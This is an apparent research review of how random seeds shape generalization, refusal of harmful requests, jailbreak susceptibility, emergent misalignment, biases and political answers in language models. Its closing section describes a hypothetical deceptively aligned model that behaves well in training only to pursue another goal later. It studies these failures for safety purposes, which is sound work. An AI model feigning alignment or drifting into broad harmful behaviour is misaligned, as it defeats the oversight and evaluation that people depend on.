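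The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Guessing scores 6%, and always giving the most common angle scores 10%. Yang and Park count a model as generalizing only if it scores above 20.5%, slightly more than the best result from models that had never seen the two regions related. Only 62 of the 278 models did, and 15 reached 30%. On questions like those in the fine-tuning data, the median model scored 89%. The mixed-question scores are each run's peak during fine-tuning, so they somewhat overstate what a developer without those questions would get.

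Models with a lower pretraining loss tended to generalize better, but the correlation was weak (−0.41). Two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized best, about as many as expected by chance. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from checkpoints with the same loss, and accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%.

To compare the two seeds directly, they took seven pretrained models and fine-tuned each one 14 times with the data in different orders.

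| Pretrained model | Lowest of 14 runs | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 33.6% | 39.2% | 44.6% |
| Good | 31.5% | 34.2% | 35.5% |
| Borderline | 16.9% | 22.8% | 34.7% |
| Borderline | 13.9% | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Borderline | 9.3% | 12.9% | 30.8% |
| Poor | 6.6% | 8.4% | 9.8% |
| Poor | 4.9% | 6.0% | 9.8% |

The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in this table, but Yang and Park chose the seven models to cover the whole range, which exaggerates the differences between them. A better estimate is 73.6%, which they got by repeating the experiment with 43 randomly chosen pretrained models and 10 fine-tuning runs each. Even in that experiment, the fine-tuning seed changed only the data order, because fine-tuning added no random weights. The fine-tuning seed still mattered a good deal for the borderline models, one of which scored from 9% to 31%.

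The pretraining seed fixes both an initialization and a data order, and neither was good or bad in itself. Yang and Park took ten seeds and pretrained a model for every combination of their initializations and orders. The seed with the highest original score lost its advantage when they separated its initialization from its order. The initialization averaged 15% with the other nine orders, and the order averaged 18% with the other nine initializations. The best new combination scored 36%, although the two seeds it came from had scored 30% and 25%. Yang and Park pretrained each combination only once, so they cannot separate a real pairing effect from any variation they would see by repeating the same combination. The results of Dodge and colleagues pointed to a similar pairing effect in fine-tuning.

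### Moving a representation from one model to another

Yang and Park propose that the models differ in the internal maps they form during pretraining. When a model reads a city's label, each layer outputs a list of numbers, and they treat the fifth layer's output as the model's representation of that city. In one test, they added each city's true coordinates to the model's internal values throughout training, and accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. Accuracy stayed at 17% when they gave each city the coordinates of some other city, so the improvement came from the correct geometry.

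They also tried to copy the representation of a good model, the teacher, into a poor one. They continued the poor model's pretraining with an extra term in the loss,

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

where h₅ is the fifth layer's output for the text x and θ stands for the poor model's weights. The term is zero when the two representations match. They then fine-tuned the model with the term still in place. Accuracy in two poor models rose from 10% and 8% to 28% and 27%. Pulling the models toward their own original representations did not help. Neither did training them to copy the teacher's next-token predictions, which left both at 7%.

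This is good evidence that the representation affects how a model generalizes, because the researchers changed it and the outcome changed. But the transfer was only partial. The teacher was one of the three best models, which all scored at least 40%. The gain also depended on keeping the extra term during fine-tuning. When Yang and Park dropped it after the first stage, one recipient reached 20% and then fell back to 13%, and the other reached only 10%.

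They repeated the transfer in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, open language models with 160 million and 410 million weights, each available with ten pretraining seeds. The fine-tuning data described invented people, including each person's city and each city's country. The models then had to name the country of 160 people for whom the data had never combined the two facts. In the weakest 160M model, copying a stronger model's representation at a layer near the output raised accuracy from 22% to 40%. A control that pulled the model toward its own original representation reached 26%. At 410M, the transfer beat the control in 22 of 24 settings that used late layers. Copying earlier layers added little or nothing.

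The Pythia experiment supports the claim about representations, but it doesn't show whether the pretraining or fine-tuning seed matters more in a language model. Yang and Park fine-tuned each model only once when they compared all ten seeds, so the scores mix the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. At 160M, the scores ranged from 21% to 32%. If the test had one question per person, a score near 26% has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, and the best and worst of ten equally good models could differ by about 11 points by chance. The range at 410M, from 30% to 54%, is too wide to be explained by chance. But one of the two 410M teachers had scored only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, and Yang and Park had chosen it because it did well when they restrained changes to its representation.

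The 73.6% estimate comes from an artificial world, and Yang and Park acknowledge that they don't know whether the result holds for larger models. Success on their task also depends heavily on whether both regions share a map, and the pretraining data allowed the models to arrange that map in many ways. Ordinary language tasks use many abilities, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

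### Do pretraining runs become more alike?

If larger models or longer training brought pretraining runs closer together, the pretraining seed would matter less in current models than in these small ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which introduced most of the Pythia runs, reports that pretraining is largely stable. The study used ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and nearly every seed reached similar accuracy within each size. Only 2 of the 50 runs were outliers, both 410M models whose loss had suddenly spiked during training. These two runs may have widened the range of scores that Yang and Park found at that size.

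Similar accuracy again concealed different answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At the end of training, κ was about 0.5 on two sets of school science questions. If the models chose each of four options equally often, they would agree on 25% of the questions by chance, and a κ of 0.5 would mean that two models trained with different seeds gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

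Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five of the Pythia seeds gave to the next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) ln [p(s)/q(s)]

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two models give to token s. It is zero when the models agree exactly. If one model gives two possible words 90% and 10% and the other gives them 50% each, it is 0.37.

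For about the first 16 steps, the models all gave nearly equal probability to every token. By step 256 they had become very similar, because all of them were predicting words by overall frequency and ignoring the context. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they became less alike as each began to use context in its own way. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models got better at predicting text while becoming less alike.

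This is some evidence that size reduces the effect of the pretraining seed, though "larger" here means at most 410 million weights. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that the models came to agree on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but ended further apart on rare words than they had started.

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) pretrained three models with a billion weights each that differed only in their seed, then trained a classifier to tell which model had written a passage. After 100 billion tokens of pretraining, the classifier was right 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When they varied only the data order or only the initialization and continued pretraining to 1 trillion tokens, the models became harder to tell apart.

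Suzuki and colleagues then fine-tuned their models to follow instructions. The classifier was right 40.3% of the time when the three models shared a base but had different fine-tuning orders, and 40.8% when they had different bases but the same fine-tuning order. By this measure, both stages contribute little, and about equally. The result is compatible with Yang and Park's, because a classifier given ordinary text is unlikely to detect an ability that only unusual questions bring out.

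Benchmark scores can still vary at this scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy differed greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, even when only the initialization changed. The loss on ordinary text varied much less. The evidence for convergence therefore applies mainly to average predictions on common text, and runs with similar average predictions can still differ in abilities that fine-tuning might use.

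### What the base model read last

Two base models can also differ in ways that appear only when training continues. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, early in pretraining, after 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a different source. One source was general web text. Another was safety text, which contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

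All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on example requests and answers, some of which taught them to refuse harmful requests. After this stage, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%, averaged over three test sets. The copies were also within about a point of each other in general ability and in following instructions. They then went through the same preference training, in which a model learns to favor the better of two answers. The answers were not specifically about safety, but as a side effect, refusal fell by 32.2 points in the web copy and by 24.0 in the safety copy.

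The gap also appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both copies learned the task equally well, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1. The safety copy kept a general tendency to refuse, and it also turned down more harmless requests.

The two copies read different text, so reshuffling the same data, as a new seed does, could not have produced this difference. Lu and colleagues ran a second experiment that comes closer to a change of data order. Two new copies each read 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web text, in opposite orders. The table shows how many points of refusal each copy lost in preference training.

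| Test set | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 34.8 | 50.7 |

Both copies had read the same material, but the one that read the safety text last lost 15 points less on average. Order alone can therefore affect how well a disposition survives later training. Kwok and colleagues, by contrast, found that early disturbances affected the loss barrier between two models more than later ones.

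A random shuffle would almost never produce an order like either of these. If the billion tokens consisted of about 250,000 passages, half of them safety text, the final tenth of a random order would nearly always be between 49% and 51% safety text, compared with 0% or 100% here. The experiment shows that the placement of large blocks of data matters, but it doesn't show that an ordinary reshuffle has any effect. Developers often pretrain in stages with different data, so they usually choose the order of blocks deliberately.

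The effect also depends on how much training came before. With the same final stage of 500 million tokens, the safety copy's advantage over the web copy was 9.1 points when the model had trained on 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points at 504 billion and about 0.5 points at 4 trillion. (These figures include some test requests that overlap with the safety text, so the 9.1 is slightly higher than the 8.2 points above.) Current models train on trillions of tokens, so a final stage of this size would probably have little effect on them.

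### What repeated fine-tuning leaves out

Lu and colleagues ran the stages after pretraining with three seeds, and the average drop in refusal had a standard deviation of less than one point across those seeds. Someone who repeated those stages on the web copy alone would have consistently measured a drop of about 32 points. They could not have known from those results that another base model, which behaved the same after supervised fine-tuning, would drop by only 24.

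Let σ_base be the standard deviation that comes from the choice of pretraining seed and σ_ft the one that comes from the fine-tuning seed. If a researcher fine-tunes one base model k times and averages the scores, the standard error of that average, as an estimate for all pretraining seeds, is

√(σ_base² + σ_ft²/k)

More fine-tuning runs reduce only the second term. In Yang and Park's random sample of 43 pretrained models, σ_base was 3.6 points and σ_ft was 2.1 points. Ten fine-tuning runs on one base model would give a standard error of 3.7 points. A researcher who used only the spread among those runs would calculate 2.1/√10, or 0.7 points, which is about five times too small. One fine-tuning run on each of ten base models would give a standard error of 1.3 points.

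The smaller figure is right for a developer who will only ever use that base model, but it is misleading as evidence for a general claim, such as "this dataset makes models safer."

The difference between two methods can vary less across seeds than either method's score, because both methods can start from the same base models. Sellam and colleagues continued the pretraining of each BERT copy on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The copies started with very different bias scores, but most of them improved, and the average fell from 0.42 to 0.26. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 3 billion weights. In every category of downstream task, training on artificial data before ordinary pretraining changed the scores in the same direction for all three seeds. Effects are not always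 this consistent. In the refusal experiment, the same preference training had a much larger effect on one base model than on another.

Researchers can test this on small models by downloading 25 versions of BERT-base, or ten of each small Pythia model, pretrained with different seeds. Most cannot test it on large models because pretraining a current model even twice is too expensive. According to van der Wal and colleagues, another team pretrained ten models with the Llama-2-7B design using different seeds but has not released them.

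## Do safety, misalignment and values change with the seed?

A disposition is a stable tendency in a model's behavior, such as refusing harmful requests or favoring one party's opinions. Researchers who study dispositions usually repeat only the fine-tuning, so most of the evidence concerns the fine-tuning seed. The seed could change the direction of fine-tuning's effect on a disposition, or only its size. If three runs make a model 10, 20 and 40 points more willing to answer harmful requests, the effect has the same direction but varies in size. A developer could then expect the next run to weaken the model's refusals, without knowing by how much.

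### Refusing harmful requests

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how much this effect depends on the seed. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, that contained no safety-related questions. For each of the four combinations of model and dataset, they did five LoRA runs with different seeds, each lasting five epochs. After every epoch, they gave the model 440 unsafe requests. The harmfulness score is the share of these requests that the model fulfilled, as judged by a second model.

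Harmfulness rose substantially in all four combinations, but the size of the rise varied. For Llama after four epochs on Dolly, the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a gap of about 9 points, or 40 requests. Some of this gap is noise, because the models sampled their answers. By the formula for a finite test, the standard error of each score is at most 2.0 points, and the scores of five equally harmful models would span at most 4.6 points on average. This was the widest range among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, so it overstates the usual effect of the seed.

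Even moderate variation across seeds can hide a smaller effect. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average with sampling than with greedy decoding. But the ranges overlapped, and Fraser and colleagues point out that a researcher with one run might have concluded the opposite.

The training data had a larger effect than the seed. When the team trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, its harmfulness rose only slightly. Whether harmfulness rises or falls also depends on the recipe. GPT-4o-mini, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, became less harmful, perhaps because OpenAI adds its own safety measures. Agreement between five seeds of one recipe is therefore weak evidence of what another recipe will do.

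The score counts only how many requests a model fulfills. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) also examines which prompts get past a model's refusals. The researchers started with 75 base models of about a billion weights each, made from 25 pretraining datasets with three pretraining seeds per dataset. They gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, for a total of 150 models. Every model answered 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times each. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the correlation between their non-refusal rates across the prompts and corrected it for sampling noise.

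| What differs between the two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the order of the post-training data | 0.984 |
| The pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| The pretraining seed and the pretraining data | 0.779 |

Repeating the safety training barely changed which prompts a model failed to refuse, while repeating the pretraining changed many of them. The post-training seed had some effect on the overall non-refusal rate, accounting for 19% of its variance (95% interval 11% to 37%), compared with 49% for the pretraining data and 32% for the base model. The two results are compatible because the first is based on correlations across prompts, which ignore the overall rate. If one model refuses five percentage points less often than another on every prompt, their correlation is still 1.

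Chang and colleagues also pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed. Both reruns used the same starting weights, data order and type of GPU, so they could differ only through non-deterministic computation. After safety training, they agreed with each other barely more than models from different pretraining seeds did. Over a whole pretraining run, rounding differences can apparently change which prompts a model refuses about as much as a new seed does.

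### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what to do when bored, an effect they call emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, it gave such answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

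Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for the same effect in 12 open models. They trained one copy of a model on insecure code and another on secure code with each of two seeds, for about 40 steps. Each copy then wrote three completions for each of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned.

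The effect in the table is the average score of the secure-code copy minus that of the insecure-code copy, so a positive number means insecure code made the model worse. The final column gives the last checkpoint before the effect became statistically significant.

| Model (weights in billions) | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 | Last safe step, seeds 100 / 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671) | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) | 8 / 8 |
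| Qwen3-235B (235) | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) | 24 / 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (70) | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | none needed / 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671) | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | none needed / 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base (30) | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | none needed / 32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (70) | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (8) | 0.22 (p = 0.287) | 0.18 (p = 0.387) | |
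| Qwen3-30B-Instruct (30) | 0.29 (p = 0.289) | 0.24 (p = 0.376) | |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (4) | −0.28 (p = 0.274) | 0.28 (p = 0.265) | |
| GPT-OSS-120B (120) | 0.11 (p = 0.732) | 0.35 (p = 0.299) | |
| GPT-OSS-20B (20) | −1.46 (p = 0.151) | −0.48 (p = 0.653) | |
| Llama-3.1-8B (8) | 0.07 (p = 0.853) | no result | |

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent in the first two models, where it was significant on both seeds, and inconsistent in the next three, where it was significant on only one. These results do not show that the seed decided whether those three models became misaligned.

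The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if insecure code had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when this probability is below 5%. For Llama-3.1-70B on seed 100, it was 5.1%. Testing whether two seeds differ requires comparing their effects with each other, not comparing each with zero. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of about 1.06 and 0.89. The effects differ by 0.95, and the standard error of that difference is √(1.06² + 0.89²), or 1.38. Two runs with the same true effect would differ by at least 0.95 about half the time.

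The same calculation for the other two inconsistent models requires assuming that both seeds had the same standard error, because the table gives one of their p-values only as "below 0.001". Under that assumption, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 14% of the time for Llama-3.1-70B and 7% for Qwen3-30B-Base. All six effects in the three inconsistent models are positive, so the seeds agree on the direction.

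Seeds can also differ in models classified as consistent. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the most consistent case, the two seeds' effects are 1.36 points apart, a larger gap than in any of the three inconsistent models. If all 720 completions from each copy were included in the averages, the standard error of that gap would be at most 0.37, and chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. But the researchers excluded completions marked as code, and the large standard errors for some models suggest that this removed many completions.

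Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which counts as unaffected, had a small positive effect with one seed and a small negative effect with the other. The gap between the two effects is 0.70, or 2.8 times its standard error. Across the eleven models with two seeds, at least one gap this extreme would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so this is suggestive evidence that the seed can change the direction of an effect that is close to zero.

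### When misalignment appears

The seed may also affect how soon a model becomes misaligned. In Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. At those checkpoints, the first run had learned 97% of the insecure coding task and the second 75%. A developer who stopped the second run at step 24 because that step was safe in the first run would have had a misaligned model.

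In the three inconsistent models, the effect became significant only after steps 28 to 36 of a 40-step run. If misalignment had developed a little more slowly, the run would have ended before the test could detect it. A difference in timing can therefore look like a difference in outcome, as it did for the small models that learned parity rules at different speeds. But the step at which the effect becomes significant depends on tests at each checkpoint, so noise also affects it.

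Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early because the runs that became misaligned had learned 93% of the task on average by their last safe checkpoint. Betley and colleagues are doubtful about this. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct for about 300 steps, with five seeds on insecure code and five on secure code. The two groups began to differ in their misaligned answers after about 40 steps. The skill of writing insecure code had started to develop earlier and kept improving afterwards, so a developer who stopped at step 40 would have given up part of it. The two teams used different models and training lengths, so both may be right about their own setups. Either way, a developer would need to check each run for misalignment instead of reusing a stopping point from an earlier one.

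### Data with a stronger effect

Fine-tuning on insecure code had a significant harmful effect in only 7 of the 23 model-seed pairs that Schreiber and Goldstein tested. When they fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became significantly misaligned. Some of the test sentences concern safety and harm, and so are closer to medical advice than to code. Part of the medical-advice result may therefore be ordinary learning of the training task.

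Other teams have also found stronger effects with bad advice. In 2025, Turner and colleagues built three datasets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on these datasets gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues write in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that emergent misalignment has proved robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including LoRA with a rank of 1.

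The format of the examples also affects misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

A simple model shows why a stronger dataset would make the effect's direction more consistent across seeds. Suppose the effects of different runs follow a normal distribution with mean μ > 0 and standard deviation σ. The share of runs with a negative effect is Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This share is 31% when the mean is half a standard deviation above zero, 2.3% at two standard deviations, and about 0.1% at three. The seed can change the size of the effect equally in all three cases, but it often changes the direction only in the first. Insecure code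 seems to have a mean effect near zero in most of the open models, whereas bad medical advice moves the mean well away from zero.

### Why runs tend to reach the broad solution

A model trained to give bad medical advice could learn to give harmful advice only about medicine, or about everything. Both rules fit the training data, just as word overlap and English syntax both fit most of MNLI. The BERT models differed greatly in how much they relied on word overlap and how much on syntax, so some seeds might similarly produce a model that is harmful only when it gives advice about medicine.

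According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that training reaches general misalignment much more easily than the narrow kind, by measures of efficiency and stability. If one solution is much easier to reach, most random starting points and data orders should lead to it. The seed would then have less influence than it had on the BERT models, where neither rule was so strongly favored.

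Zhang and colleagues tried to find an exception. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice several times with different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, while others repeatedly raised it again, which might push a model from one low-loss region into another. They then looked for runs that had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than another run. Such a run would have learned the narrow task at least as well with less general harm.

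They found no clear case. The largest such advantage was small and kept shrinking as they tested the models on more answers. A real difference would level off at its true size, so this looks like sampling noise. In most of their other experiments, too, models that fitted the narrow data better were more broadly misaligned.

This evidence about seeds is indirect because the team changed the learning schedule, which is part of the recipe. The search also used only one model and one dataset. But some of these schedules probably disturb training more than a reshuffle would. If they did not produce a better-aligned model at the same loss, an ordinary change of seed is less likely to do so.

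A small amount of evidence also comes from inside the models. In an online forum comment, a researcher described a preliminary check on Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on bad medical advice with three seeds each. For every run, the researcher listed the 200 internal features (recurring patterns in the model's activity) that had changed most. All three seeds shared 145 of the 200 for Llama and 158 for Qwen. All ten Llama features that had earlier appeared relevant to misalignment were on every list, but only five of the ten such Qwen features were.

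The researcher found 93% to 100% of one seed's top 100 features among another seed's top 200. This suggests that fine-tuning on bad medical advice changes much the same things inside a model whatever the seed, although nobody appears to have repeated the check with more runs. The cutoff of 200 is arbitrary, and a feature ranked just below it counts as missing.

Misalignment can take a different internal form when the training data differs. For each misaligned model, Li and colleagues calculated the direction in its internal activity that goes with misaligned answers. In an OLMo model with 32 billion weights, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. The figure for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, which means those directions were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made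 that model more misaligned. So even if models trained on one dataset with different seeds agreed, that would not show that misalignment takes the same form in every model.

### Cognitive biases

Language models also show some of the systematic errors that psychologists have found in people. With anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number in a question shifts the answer toward that number. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 such biases. For anchoring, they asked a model what share of a budget it would allocate, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between its answers, scaled to between −1 and 1. The score is positive when the model shows the expected human bias and negative when it errs in the opposite direction.

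They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with LoRA on two collections of instructions with answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three seeds for each pairing of model and collection, for a total of 12 runs.

The strength of a bias often depended on the seed. Some biases were stable, but others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

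The researchers also compared their runs with existing versions of the two models that other developers had fully fine-tuned on similar data. After averaging over the three seeds, the correlation with the existing models across the 32 biases was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. In more than two thirds of cases, the majority of seeds gave a bias the same direction as in the existing model, or the difference was too small to be significant. The seed may not explain all of the remaining mismatches, because the researchers used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning and trained T5 on far less of the Flan data.

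The base model had a clearer influence. One test measures whether a model judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is. On one version of it, the existing fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50 and the existing OLMo scored −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most T5 runs still scored above zero and most OLMo runs still scored below zero.

They compared the models' overall patterns of scores by treating each model's 32 scores as a point and measuring the distances between points. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. For instruction data, the averages were 1.24 for models with the same data and 1.28 for models with different data, hardly different from a random grouping. The base model affected the scores more than the instruction data did, and the same was true for versions of Llama-2 and Mistral that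 other people had fine-tuned.

But two models with the same base were only 11% closer together than two with different bases, so the base model accounts for only part of the differences between models. The experiment shows that the choice of base model matters, but it can't isolate the effect of the pretraining seed because the two base models also differ in architecture, size and pretraining data.

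### Political opinions

The largest set of repeated runs on values comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They took 200 American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. From rephrased versions of some of these questions they built 11 training sets, in which the Democratic answer appeared in 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples. After training, the agreement score is

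D / (D + R)

where D and R are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the Democratic and the Republican majority answer. A model that simply reflected a training set with 60% Democratic answers would score 0.60. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.72 after supervised fine-tuning, so training had amplified the majority.

Liu and colleagues also tested recipes that add further stages of DPO, a form of preference training, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the better of several answers the model produces. They ran all five recipes on three base models with three seeds each. The seed changed the data order, the LoRA initialization and the answers the model sampled during GRPO. The table shows the typical standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds, combined over the 11 training sets.

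| Recipe | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Then DPO, then GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Then GRPO, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

The general pattern of amplification appeared with all three seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.01 to 0.08, which is small given that the composition of the training set could move the agreement score almost from 0 to 1. For supervised fine-tuning of Llama on the 60% mixture, the amplification was 0.12, nearly three times the typical spread between seeds.

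The limited number of questions may explain much of that spread. If the researchers trained on about half of the 200 questions and held back the rest, the scores in the table come from about 100 questions. Chance could then give a score of 0.70 a standard deviation of up to 0.046.

Where amplification is weak, a change of this size could affect whether it appears. With DPO followed by GRPO, Llama scored 0.74 after training on 80% Democratic answers, slightly below the share in the data.

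The team suggests that GRPO varies more in two of the models because it adds another source of randomness. The model learns from answers it samples itself, so different samples lead to different rewards. In all three models, adding DPO directly after supervised fine-tuning reduced the spread.

It is less certain that the repeated pattern is a political preference. The models answered by choosing a numbered option, and when Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the trend usually reversed too, so training on more Democratic answers made the model choose fewer of them. The models had apparently learned in part to favor certain option numbers. All three seeds would reproduce that habit too, because every run of a recipe saw the same questions with the same numbering. The seed comparison also covers only party, although the main experiments included education and religion.

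### Where there are too few runs

Many results on misalignment come from a single run. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, training each of the 104 combinations once, and measured eight kinds of harmful behavior, such as deception and discrimination. Overall scores, where 0 means no change and 1 is the worst possible result, ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

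Their confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test items, as they acknowledge, so close rankings could change with the seed. Gemma-3-12B scored 0.220 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.197, with intervals that do not overlap. Each score is an average over 13 runs, which reduces the effect of chance in any one run. But if single runs varied independently between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two such averages would still have a standard deviation of 0.04. Chance could then easily explain the gap of 0.023 between Gemma and Qwen, but not the gap of 0.26 between Ministral and the next model.

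For most datasets, the team also trained a harmless version with the same prompts and seed. They argue that training randomness therefore cannot explain a difference between the two. The shared seed does give both runs the same starting values and data order. But the effect of harmful answers might be larger with one seed than with another, and checking this would require training with more seeds.

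The evidence is strongest that large effects keep the same direction across seeds. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals in two small open models with every seed, and one-sided opinion data shifted survey answers the same way each time. The size of these effects varied, as did the strength of individual cognitive biases. Training on bad advice seems to cause emergent misalignment in many models, but most of that evidence compares different models and datasets instead of repeated runs of one recipe. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model in any of these experiments, was fine-tuned on insecure code twice. It became misaligned both times, but two runs are too few to estimate how often it would not.

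## Can the outcome of a training run be predicted?

A developer who could predict misalignment from a training recipe would not have to train a harmful model to discover it. But even someone who perfectly understood the recipe behind the 100 BERT models could not have predicted a particular run's score on HANS, because all 100 runs used the same recipe. They could have predicted the average and spread of the scores.

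If y is the outcome of a run and r its recipe, the variance of outcomes over many runs of many recipes splits into two parts:

Var(y) = Var(E[y | r]) + E[Var(y | r)]

The variance in outcomes across runs of different recipes is the sum of two parts, the variance between the recipes' averages and the average run-to-run variance within a recipe. No forecast based on the recipe alone can reduce the second part. Suppose the outcome is yes-or-no, such as whether the model becomes misaligned, and the answer is yes in a share p of a recipe's runs. The best forecast from the recipe alone is then a probability of p, and its expected squared error is p(1 − p). That is 0.09 when one run in ten produces a misaligned model and 0.25 when half do.

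### High and low path dependence

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, usually discuss predictability in terms of path dependence, which is how much the final model's behavior depends on the details of the training process. An essay on an online alignment forum contrasts two extremes. When path dependence is high, small changes in training can lead to very different models, and what a model learns early limits what it can become. When path dependence is low, nearly every run ends at the same solution.

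| What the developer has | With high path dependence | With low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| One finished run | A poor guide to the next run | A good guide to the next run |
| An early checkpoint | Often a good guide to the finished model | Unreliable, since later training may replace what it shows |
| The recipe | Too little, because the order in which the model learns things also matters | Enough in principle, given a theory of which solutions training favors |

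Real training may fit neither column. The essay lists eight properties that researchers could test separately, and it suggests only tentatively that they occur together. Fine-tuning BERT on MNLI looks path dependent in several of these respects, since runs differed and fell into two groups, and models well inside a group stayed there. Other properties are harder to test, such as whether the internal mechanisms a model learns early survive to the end of training, or whether a simple rule predicts the result (for example, that training finds the smallest mechanism that works).

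### Deceptive alignment

Much of the interest in path dependence comes from a worry about deception. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2022) describes a model that behaves well in training only because good behavior helps it pursue some other goal later. During training, it behaves the same as a model with the intended goal, so which of the two a developer gets depends on which solutions training tends to find.

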